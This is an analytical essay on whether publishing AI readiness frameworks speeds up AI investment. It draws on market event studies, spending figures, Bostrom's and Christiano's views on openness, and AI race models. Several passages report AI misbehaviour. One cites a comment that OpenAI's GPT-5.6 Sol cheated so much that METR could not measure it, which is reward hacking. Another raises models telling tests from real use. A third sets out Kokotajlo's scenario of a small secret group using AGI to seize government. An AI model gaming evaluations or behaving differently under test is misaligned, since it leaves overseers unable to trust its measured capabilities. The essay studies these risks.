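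Yields on US Treasury bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities around the AI releases, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were releases. Using 15 trading days either side of a release, and correcting for the many bonds they tested, they got a p-value of 0.039, meaning that random dates would produce so large a movement about 4% of the time. With 30 days either side, the p-value was 0.132, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected AGI sooner. The falls around the other 13 were smaller and statistically insignificant.

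Investors seem to respond to news about AI progress, even in markets that have little to do with AI, but it is much less clear what they conclude from it. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Other explanations would also fit. For example, AI profits might go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy bonds, or faster growth might make government debt safer.

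Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, complicated the finding by adding open models, whose weights anyone can download. Across 47 releases, yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed models and rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. How close a model was to the best available made no meaningful difference. Investors may therefore be responding more to who will profit from the technology than to the technology itself.

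At least one large investor has used published research on AI's economic effects. The bond manager PIMCO cited Andrews and Farboodi in arguing that AI could be good for bonds over the medium term, an argument that favors government debt.

Share prices have moved more sharply. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compared share price movements around the releases of two Chinese models that came close to the best American ones. Around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, because the model's low reported training costs made investors doubt that AI would need as many chips. Around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while the rival Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga did not try to estimate how much of these movements each release caused, because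 both periods contained plenty of other news, including company earnings and, in 2026, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

The eighteen months after the DeepSeek share-price fall matter more to the roadmap argument than the fall itself. Demand for AI chips did not decline, and use of both open and closed models grew. One of the sharpest falls in AI-related shares on record did little to slow scaling. A one-day move in share prices caused by a policy paper would be even weaker evidence of when advanced AI will arrive.

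Only one of these event studies includes anything like societal analysis. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measured abnormal returns for 31 companies around several Anthropic announcements. An abnormal return is the part of a share's movement that its usual relationship with a benchmark does not explain. One of the announcements was a March 5, 2026 report on AI's effect on jobs. Over the three days around it, 16 banks, insurers and payments companies had an average abnormal return of −3.06%, while eight companies that service old computer systems had an average close to zero.

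That looks like an effect of research about society, but the study's design can't establish it. The benchmark was a group of seven software and infrastructure companies, so any bad news for banks that week, or good news for software, would have produced the same pattern. The benchmark also included Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest spenders on AI, and its average abnormal return is zero by construction, so the study could not have detected a rise in investment in AI developers as a group. In the most striking result, companies servicing old systems had an abnormal return of −6.39% over the three days centred on February 24, which the paper links to Anthropic's coding tools. But nearly all of that loss came on February 23, when investors were also reacting to the Citrini essay and the new tariffs, and the figure shrinks to −0.92% when the window leaves out that day. The paper's author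 calls the exercise exploratory.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they discussed and tested whether companies more exposed to each kind had different returns. The results varied by risk. One measure tended to be high when AI policy was getting more attention and becoming clearer, and the companies most exposed to it did relatively well at those times. This gives some support to the idea that investors welcome a predictable legal environment, which a readiness framework might help create. But the articles reflect a decade of AI policy developments, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one document.

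### Why model releases are a poor guide to policy papers

When a company releases a model, investors learn what it can do, what it costs and which competitors it threatens, and customers can start paying for it that day. A policy paper makes an argument about what might happen later. Investors have to judge whether the argument is right, and often whether a government will act on it, before the paper affects the value of anything. Even the Citrini essay differed from most policy papers, since an investment firm wrote it for investors and it named particular companies.

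It is also hard to date the arrival of new information. A model has a release date, but Andrews and Farboodi found that yields began to move 10 to 15 trading days earlier, perhaps because outside testers already had access. Policy papers circulate as drafts, and their authors brief officials and present the findings at workshops, sometimes for months, so there may be no single day on which the information arrived.

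A small effect would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose the shares of AI companies, as a group, typically move about 1% a day, and readiness frameworks raise them by 0.1% on average. The uncertainty in an average over *n* publications is 1%/√*n*. For the effect to be twice that uncertainty, a study would need about 400 comparable publications, each on a separate day with no other systematic influence on prices. Far fewer exist, so the absence of a measured effect is weak evidence that there is none. A 0.1% rise would not be trivial, since it would add $10 billion to the value of companies worth $10 trillion, though very little of that would reach construction budgets.

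### How much money would matter

Published analysis would need a large effect on investors to noticeably change current spending. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*). Estimates vary with the companies and items included. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives $380 billion for the five largest technology companies in 2025 and reports forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Some of this spending is not on AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

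Suppose that a publication really did add some sum *s* to this spending. If spending of $725 billion is growing by 77% a year, the addition puts it ahead of schedule by

ln(1 + *s*/725) / ln(1.77) years, with *s* in billions of dollars.

| Extra spending | Share of $725 billion | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, the previous section's example | 0.01% | about 2 hours |
| $1.5 billion, the *Situational Awareness* fund in October 2025 | 0.2% | about 32 hours |
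| $10 billion, the fund after its losses in July 2026 | 1.4% | about 9 days |
| $45 billion, the fund at its height | 6.2% | about 5½ weeks |

The figure in the last row is larger than one might expect, but it is calculated as if every dollar in the fund became extra spending on data centres within a year. Much of the $45 billion probably came from rising prices of shares the fund already owned, and buying shares from other investors doesn't fund construction. The row excludes money the fund borrowed, but that also went largely into existing shares.

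The times in the table also refer to spending rather than AI progress, and higher prices would absorb some of the extra money. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's record budget to more expensive memory chips, more than twice what Aschenbrenner's fund had left in July. However, the table leaves out the investor feedback loop, which could make any of these sums larger.

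Microsoft spent $41 billion in a single quarter, 70% more than a year earlier, and said this was to meet customer demand, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses* (2026). Companies would tell shareholders this whatever their real reasons, but Google's cloud revenue did grow by 63% in a year, which suggests that the demand is real. A company with customers waiting for computing power has a better reason to build a data centre than any policy institute's analysis could give it.

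Altman claimed that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first investors, when the field was so small that a few million dollars could have done more for AI progress than a few billion would now. Small sums can still make a large difference to a new company with an unusual idea, or to a country without an AI industry. But for a decision about publishing in 2026, Altman's example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, unless the framework's likely readers include people who might fund something that nobody is funding yet.

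### Do investors already know?

Defenders of publication can also reply that serious investors know what insiders know and don't need policy papers. The executives who set the largest AI budgets are insiders themselves, and Aschenbrenner's career gives the reply some support. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI and hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, Roytburg reports, and several of the fund's backers were prominent in the industry. Yields also move before a model's release, which suggests that some information reaches traders early.

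Yet investors do not always act promptly on public information. DeepSeek published R1 and its technical details on January 20, 2025, but prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after outside analysts had written about the model and figures on its use had appeared. Citrini's readers already knew that AI might hurt software companies, since they had been selling those companies' shares all month. In both cases, analysis of public information seems to have changed when investors acted, and perhaps how many did. An investor may also wait to act on a familiar idea until other investors seem likely to believe it, and a widely read publication can provide that signal.

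The reply is therefore stronger against the claim that a framework would teach investors something new than against the claim that it would draw their attention to what is already known. How much attention a document draws depends heavily on how many people read it. The first post linking to Citrini's essay had 4.5 million views by Monday morning, and few readiness frameworks will ever get a thousandth as many.

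## What is the case for publishing?

A readiness framework could be worth publishing even if it attracted some extra money to AI and so left society less time to prepare, as long as its help with preparation outweighed the lost time. Many supporters of openness expect little time to be lost, and they also think secrecy has its own dangers.

### Which kinds of openness help

Five years after cataloguing information hazards, Bostrom considered how much AI developers should reveal about their work. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) and its journal version (Bostrom, 2017) treat openness as several separate choices, since a developer can publish its safety methods and still keep its source code secret. Bostrom judged each kind by its effect on two long-term problems: making very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it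 to use it for the common good.

| What the developer reveals | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risks | Outsiders can use the methods and improve them | Other technical secrets may leak out as well | Good, provided little else leaks |
| Goals and governance | Projects with widely shared aims gain support, and rivals trust each other more | Few | Generally welcome |
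| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and others can plan ahead | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Source code and science | Useful technology spreads quickly and cheaply | More developers end up close to the lead | Good in the near term, risky in the final stages |

Openness about goals helps because a developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it. But a company can announce admirable goals and drop them later. Bostrom similarly argued that promises to share technology reassure nobody if the company can easily break them.

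Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it would make competition closer. Suppose a team needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its AI works. If every rival has the same algorithms, a team that stops for six months loses the lead to a less careful one. Bostrom worried less about the speed of development, because a little more openness would probably have only a modest effect on it. This counts against the roadmap argument, which is about speed. A readiness framework also gives rivals no algorithms that would help them catch up.

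A readiness framework combines risk analysis, which Bostrom wanted developers to share, with expectations about future capabilities, which he had mixed views about sharing. Foresight lets governments prepare for a risk before it arrives and spend more on the problems that turn out to need it. It also lets a government see when it would have to step in to take over a leading AI project, and Bostrom was unsure whether that would be good. Developers who learn how close their rivals are may also take more risks, at least in one simple model of an AI race. On balance, though, Bostrom thought it would be good for many people to have more foresight, and noted that this requires openness about plans and capabilities but not about technical details.

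### Why outsiders may see what insiders miss

Secrecy stops outsiders from helping to make AI safer or more capable. Bostrom suggested that safety gains more from outside help than capability does, because developers get better feedback on what their AI can do than on whether it is safe. A team that overestimates its model's abilities finds out when the model fails a task, but it may not discover that it overestimated the model's safety until there is an accident. Optimism can therefore distort judgements about safety more than judgements about capability, and people who did not build the system are less likely to share that optimism.

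Outsiders may also have better motives. Everyone benefits from safer AI, but a developer earns most of its money from capable AI. Volunteers and charitable funders may therefore put a larger share of their effort into safety than the developer would. For an unusually conscientious developer, this is instead a reason not to publish, since less careful outsiders would dilute its efforts. Bostrom added that most groups will consider themselves unusually conscientious whether they are or not.

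A readiness framework might set a threshold at the wrong level, or list a gap that a government closed last year. Private review can catch some of these errors. People who favour caution in biosecurity argue that it provides most of the benefit of publication, because the scientists and officials who need to know about a given biological risk are few and easy to identify. That is much less true of society's readiness for AI. The Australian trial of Gandhi and colleagues' framework covered topics from medical stockpiles to the cybersecurity workforce, and no author could name in advance everyone who might notice an error in an assessment that broad.

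### Christiano's argument for sharing capability information

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in more detail that publication is worth some acceleration in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Christiano had helped to start the evaluation team that later became METR, and wrote the post at the team's request. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious that so many considerations favoured the team's work, but said he had supported the team because he already held these views.

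Christiano wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, results, and observations about what AI systems do well or badly. He was thinking especially of language-model agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. He would even have shared some details of how to build better agents when these were hard to separate from the results.

Christiano expected such information to make people handle AI more carefully. A company that underestimates its model may do too little to prevent its theft, or wrongly assume the model cannot tell a test from real use. Clear evidence also makes reckless policies harder to defend. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent, although he admitted the effect was hard to quantify.

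The same information could attract investment, but Christiano expected it to influence policy more. By 2023 many people were already scaling AI as fast as they could and running into shortages of computing power and trained scientists, so adding more enthusiasts would achieve less and less. Policy seemed to depend heavily on whether people agreed about the facts. A published result that someone without technical experience can understand also helps legislators more than it helps people who work with language models every day, who already have a good sense of what the models can do.

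Christiano also doubted that any one publication could speed up AI much, because progress depends on so many other things, including chips, customers and the supply of engineers. He disagreed with the history of chain-of-thought prompting that Conjecture's staff had given. He said that several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. In his account, it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. If several people usually make the same discovery independently, a publication that hints at it does less to bring it forward.

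Christiano's argument also implies that withholding results is not the cautious choice. If poor public understanding could lead to catastrophe, keeping results private is risky too.

### What a day of acceleration costs

Speeding up AI by one day might reduce society's time to prepare by less than a day. Investment today uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise have made later, so later progress is slower. For work on language-model agents, Christiano guessed that a day of acceleration now leads to about half a day of delay later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of preparation is about twice as valuable once AI is very powerful, because researchers can then study real failures and policymakers take the subject more seriously.

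Let *g* be the number of days given back and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net cost of one day of acceleration, measured in present days, is

1 − *gv*.

With Christiano's central guesses, the net loss is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Advanced AI arrives half a day sooner, but society loses one day of preparation now and gains half a day later, when preparation is twice as useful. If *g* is 0, society loses the full day. If *g* is 0.9, the net loss is −0.8, so acceleration leaves society better off by the equivalent of 0.8 days.

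| Days given back (*g*) | Net cost if a later day is worth the same (*v* = 1) | Net cost if a later day is worth twice as much (*v* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 days | 2 days |
| 0 | 1 day | 1 day |
| 0.5 | 0.5 days | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 days | −0.8 days |

The row for *g* = −0.5 and the column for *v* = 1 are illustrations, but Christiano allowed for negative values of *g*. Speeding up everything that contributes to AI by one day must bring advanced AI exactly one day closer, so *g* must average zero across all kinds of progress. Christiano expected it to be above zero for software and well below zero for better or more plentiful chips. A framework that led investors to build chip factories could therefore bring advanced AI more than a day closer for every day of acceleration.

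The investor feedback loop would also push *g* down by speeding up later progress. Christiano knew of this objection, but he thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite, and that nobody had properly set out the case for momentum. The revenue growth that Todd describes came after Christiano wrote, and it makes that case look stronger.

The value of *v* has probably changed as well. Christiano's calculation depends on exchanging less valuable early days for more valuable later ones, but if very powerful AI is now close, the current days are already among the valuable ones. With *v* at 1 and *g* still at 0.5, each day of acceleration loses half a day. Better public understanding should also be worth more now, so the change isn't by itself a reason for secrecy.

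Christiano's overall "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing capability information are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. This ratio does not come from the calculation above, since zero harm would make it infinite. Christiano applied it to AI capability information in general. He thought extra investment in AI was somewhat harmful overall, though much less so than many people feared. He gave no separate figures for benefits and harm, which makes the ratio hard to test.

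### How Christiano's expectations have held up

Christiano expected dangerous capabilities to be a major influence on policy, and events in Washington in 2026 partly bear this out. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World) reports that about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, used it to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but within about two months the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use the company's new models anyway, according to *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026). On June 2, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models before release. He had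 revoked President Biden's order on AI 17 months earlier, according to *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026).

Mythos may not fully explain the government's response. One of Axios's sources for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that work on a review framework had begun before the model caused alarm. The response was also modest. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Washington think tank CSIS notes that the White House delayed the order and softened its language, which CSIS took as a sign of technology executives' influence. In September the president and leading AI companies agreed on an accord whose terms Basu (2026) summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

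New capabilities thus changed officials' concerns more than their requirements for companies. It is also unclear how much published analysis contributed to that change. The forum answer in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV* predicted that only an obvious change in capabilities, or an event that frightened the public, would cause alarm. Mythos fits that prediction at least as well as it fits Christiano's, because officials were reacting to a model that could find thousands of flaws in software they relied on.

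*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 post by someone who had contributed a task to METR's tests, directly challenges Christiano's claim that published results mainly inform outsiders. It argues that METR's time-horizon graph helps investors and AI companies more than the public. The post mentions Sequoia's essay and an article in the *Atlantic* that used the graph as evidence against an AI bubble. It also compares the graph to Moore's law, a prediction about the pace of progress in computer chips. Gordon Moore, who made the prediction and co-founded a chip company, later called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies invested to keep up with it.

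A commenter on the post replies that AI improves with computing power and training whether or not anyone graphs its progress, and that METR published this graph only in March 2025, after several of the models on it had come out. Other defenders of the graph say that AI companies already expected AI to start improving itself, but the public did not. If the graph were setting the industry's pace, they would expect companies to write time-horizon targets into their plans and ask METR how to improve their agents. These are reasonable tests, although a private investor could act on the graph without leaving these signs. The evidence from Sequoia shows that "outsiders" is too broad a category, because it includes large investors as well as legislators.

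Diminishing returns have also restrained investment less than Christiano's argument might suggest. In 2023 he described developers spending billions of dollars on scaling language models, whereas the largest technology companies' budgets for 2026 run to hundreds of billions. Each additional dollar may still buy less than the last, but far more money turned out to be available.

Of Christiano's expectations, the one about reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, has held up worst. He thought agents might become as useful as people before this was a serious problem, because they would work in steps that humans could follow and approve. Critics replied at the time that developers would instead train agents directly on long, complicated tasks, and reinforcement learning of this kind has since become an important source of progress. According to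 a comment on *Measuring is not enough anymore*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not establish its time horizon. This undermines Christiano's claim that faster progress on agents might itself be good for safety, but not the case for publishing evaluations, since outsiders could hardly have learned about the cheating otherwise.

### How far the argument applies to readiness frameworks

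A readiness framework should cause less acceleration than the publications Christiano defended, because it contains no test tasks or agent designs. But it may also do less good. Christiano expected policymakers to respond to evidence of what AI can do, and most frameworks contain little new evidence of that kind.

His ratio therefore doesn't automatically apply to a framework. Suppose that publishing test results brings benefits seven times as large as the harm from acceleration. A framework with a tenth of the benefits and a fiftieth of the harm would have a ratio of 35. If it had a tenth of the benefits and the same harm, the ratio would be 0.7, and withholding the framework would be better. The first case seems more realistic for a list of gaps in public services, but the second is possible for a striking forecast that investors read and ministers ignore.

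A framework's main advantage is that it tells people what to do. *A new AI model just changed the cybersecurity game. Washington wasn't ready*, from the think tank AEI, argues that the American government has no reliable way to understand new capabilities as they emerge, so all its policies are reactive. A government that had already agreed on thresholds and listed defences would have less to improvise when the next model like Mythos arrived. But CSIS's account suggests this benefit is limited, because if technology executives can delay and soften an order that officials have already drafted, better analysis alone won't produce a stronger one.

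Even the critic of METR's graph might approve of many readiness frameworks, because *Measuring is not enough anymore* praises evaluations that imply how AI development should change, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model. A framework that tells governments to screen DNA orders is at least as clear about what to do next. A framework made up mainly of dated capability milestones would be more like Moore's law, but companies would treat the dates as a schedule only if its authors had considerable influence in the industry.

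### Secrecy and concentrated power

An older argument for openness is that secrecy leaves too few people in control. Krakovna noted in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people feared concentrating control over creating AGI and choosing its values. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how such a concentration of power could happen.

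Kokotajlo estimated that an AI company typically has a new capability for three to nine months before the public hears about it. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer, while using it to build more powerful systems. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and concluded that it would not. Kokotajlo predicted that an AGI project would face arguments with equally high stakes, but more speculation and fewer calculations.

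If this group wrongly concluded that a dangerous system was safe, nobody outside the group could correct the mistake. If the system was safe and obedient, the group could use it to take over the government. Telling the president might not help, because a president who was already part of the secret might treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo had once hoped that responsible people would reach AGI first, but later concluded that even they would be tempted to abuse so much power. Under his compromise, an AI company would keep its model weights secret to keep them from terrorists, but would publish its models' capabilities and its safety case, the argument that the system is not endangering people. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to models the company was still using internally. Kokotajlo thought this could put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower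 into checking the safety case and studying the models.

The best objection is that publishing capabilities could show other American companies which lines of research work and help them raise money. These companies may be much worse than foreign spies at uncovering each other's secrets, so they may not already have this information. Supporters of openness answer that investors and people in the industry already know most of what is happening. The public hears the same claims but can dismiss them as hype until a credible source confirms them.

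Kokotajlo's argument is about companies that hide their own systems, so it applies only indirectly to independent researchers, who rarely have such secrets to reveal. But if independent researchers withhold their work, governments and voters have to rely more on what AI companies tell them. Sharing a framework with a few trusted officials solves only part of this problem, because it helps people in power prepare but leaves out the legislators, judges and journalists who are supposed to keep them in check.

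### Who gets to take part in the discussion

Openness also matters because AI will affect people who have no say in how companies build it. Bostrom described a disagreement between technocrats and supporters of direct democracy. The democrats think the issues are too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders, who may put their own interests first. The technocrats fear that a wide public debate would produce "more heat than light". They cite Europe's debate over genetically modified crops, in which they believe public involvement held back useful technology.

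The technocrats' example does little to support withholding a readiness framework for fear of accelerating AI, because if public debate slowed down genetically modified crops, it might slow down AI as well. The example raises a stronger concern that a frightened public could demand measures that are popular but ineffective.

Public concern may also have little effect. CSIS describes most Americans as deeply sceptical about AI's benefits, but the administration still chose light regulation, even with midterm elections approaching. These voters seem to need influence more than information. A framework could still help them turn general distrust into specific demands, such as a legal duty to screen DNA orders.

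### Open strategy, closed technical detail

Some people who study catastrophic risks propose a compromise of discussing strategy openly but keeping dangerous technical details secret. They point out that an attacker needs detailed knowledge of only one method, while a defender needs a complete list of the risks to decide which to tackle first. Publishing the list without instructions should therefore help defenders more than attackers. If researchers keep each risk secret within its own field, nobody can compare them, and money may go to the most discussed danger instead of the most serious one.

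Critics of this position doubt that strategy and technical detail can be separated so easily, since an idea hazard can be dangerous without any detail. Even a remark that nobody is studying some technology's potential for misuse could prompt someone who would misuse it to look into it. They also point out that an author who keeps an analysis secret can still publish it later, while publication can't be undone.

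Waiting to publish can also have irreversible effects. If someone had persuaded the designers of the programming language C to build in stronger protection against common errors, and other programmers to avoid insecure languages, the world would now have much less insecure software to replace. Societies may similarly become dependent on AI systems before anyone has publicly discussed the safeguards. On the other hand, computer-security researchers normally tell the company responsible about a flaw and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Someone writing a readiness framework could likewise warn a ministry about a missing law, but passing one may take years and often requires public support.

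The compromise has a more basic weakness against the roadmap argument, because it was designed with malicious attackers in mind. Removing technical details makes an attack harder, but investors can decide to spend more on AI without knowing how to build it. A minister would lose almost nothing if a report left out the engineering obstacle that is holding back automated AI research, but would lose much more if it left out the forecast, because the minister needs to know when the protections have to be ready.

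## What do models of AI races say about sharing information?

Bostrom's doubts about revealing capabilities rest partly on a mathematical model he helped build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The teams were often more likely to cause a disaster if they knew one another's capabilities. Later researchers added luck to the model and found that this knowledge usually makes the race safer, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Both results concern what competitors know about each other, so they apply only indirectly to a readiness framework.

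### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Each team in the model starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

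A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With *e* at 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with *e* at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams know that one leads by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which gives it a payoff of just under 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3, so it has no reason to try to win. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by overtaking it. The leader's safety level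 is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a winner with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team takes precautions because it expects to win anyway, while a weak team cuts safety to improve its chances. The weak team's choice rarely matters, because it wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When *µ* is large, it is less common for every team to be weak than for the top two to be close in capability. Teams that don't know their own capability all choose the same safety level.

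The percentages below follow from the model's formulas, with *n* for the number of teams and *x* for a team's own capability.

| What teams know | Safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk: 2 teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 67% | 78% |
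| Everyone's | Leader's lead/*e* | 42% | 67% | 67% |

With two bitter rivals, each increase in knowledge makes a disaster more likely. With five, what the teams know matters much less, because competition has already made the race dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues note an exception, shown in the last column. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than capability, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

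### What changes when luck matters

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which is rarely true of research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed that assumption. They considered two states developing a dangerous military technology, and again made each state's performance *k* equal to its capability minus its safety level, *s*. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

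Pr(*i* wins) = exp(*mk*ᵢ) / [exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)].

Here *m* is decisiveness, which determines how far a small lead raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* becomes very large, the better performer always wins, as in the older model. With enmity written as *η*, state *i*'s expected payoff and the chance of disaster are

payoff = *s*ᵢ Pr(*i* wins) + (1 − *η*) *s*ⱼ Pr(*j* wins)

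disaster = 1 − *s*ᵢ Pr(*i* wins) − *s*ⱼ Pr(*j* wins).

Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the overall risk by averaging the second formula over all the capabilities the two states might have. They did this for three cases: unknown, in which neither state knows either capability; private, in which each knows only its own; and public, in which both know both.

The payoff formula has a simple solution when the rival states are equally capable and know it. If one state cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4. Winning instead of losing raises its payoff by *ηs*, so the expected gain is *mηsε*/4. The expected loss is *ε*/2, because the state wins half the time and its own AI is then less safe. The solution is the safety level at which the gain equals the loss, *s* = 2/(*ηm*), or full safety if that expression exceeds 1.

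| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety level of equal rivals, *η* = 0.9 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% |

Most rivals are not exactly equal, so the overall risk is lower than in the last column. In one of the paper's simulations, *µ* is 1.44 and *η* is 0.9. Without luck, states in the unknown condition choose a safety level of 1.44/(2 × 0.9) = 0.8, which makes the risk 20%. The older model's formulas give a risk of 49.5% for both private and public information. With luck, private information is more dangerous than public information when *m* is below 6 and less dangerous when *m* is above 6. The unknown condition is always at least as safe as the private one, and its risk at *m* = 6 is about 5%.

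Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If rivals learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to gamble and the stronger one can be careful without much risk of losing. If they learn that they are close, they cut corners to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, because even close rivals then gain little by cutting corners. Revealing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck plays little part.

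The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own force, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented much of this buildup. Sputnik, on the other hand, was a real achievement by a close rival, and the American government responded by giving its delayed satellite project a higher priority. These examples fit the model but do not test it. Khrushchev's boast was false, so it was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

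Rivals who learn that they are far apart may not always ease off. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study of international races, finds that a lagging state holds back a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or that state isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous, whatever the rivals know, when the loser's own tests could cause a disaster, because each rival then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

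Whether developers should reveal their capabilities thus depends on how decisive the AI race is, and nobody has measured that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected decisiveness to be low in a new field and high in the final stages or when a technology builds on an existing one. In a forum post about their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observed that leading AI companies published results on capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to the older model's prediction. They also warned against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own. Since then, AI progress has become faster and its trend easier to measure. This suggests the race has become more decisive, which weakens the case for revealing capabilities.

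### What a readiness framework could change in a race

A readiness framework rarely reveals how capable a particular developer is, so publishing one barely changes what developers know about each other's capabilities. It could still affect how governments and companies see the race.

A government might conclude from a framework that losing the race would be disastrous for its security. In the model, this raises enmity (*η*), which covers both hostility between rivals and the harm from losing. If *m* is 6, two equal rivals with *η* at 0.5 choose a safety level of 2/(0.5 × 6) = 0.67. Raising *η* to 0.9 reduces it to 0.37. A framework that made progress sound rapid and certain could instead raise the value of *m* that rivals believe in. With *η* at 0.5, raising *m* from 6 to 10 lowers safety from 0.67 to 0.4. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against this kind of hype about new technologies.

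A framework can also persuade rivals that a disaster would be worse than they thought. Suppose *m* is 6, *η* is 0.5, and rivals believe a disaster would still leave them with 40% of the value of winning. They would choose a safety level of only 0.4. Convincing them that a disaster would leave them nothing would raise that level to 0.67, but if the same document also raised *η* to 0.9, the level would be 0.37, slightly lower than at the start. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters which message a reader remembers, a warning also made in the 2023 essay on spreading messages.

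These models also measure a different harm from the one in the roadmap argument. They calculate the chance that the winner causes a disaster, but not when advanced AI arrives. A publication that made developers work faster without making them less careful would do no harm in either model.

### Newer models of warnings and restraint

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a decision closer to that of whether to publish. An AI company finds evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. People responsible for defences can act on the warning, but a rival may take it as a sign that the company is ahead and make its next investment sooner. Companies with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. A sensible rival therefore treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than it would if every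 company had to report what it found.

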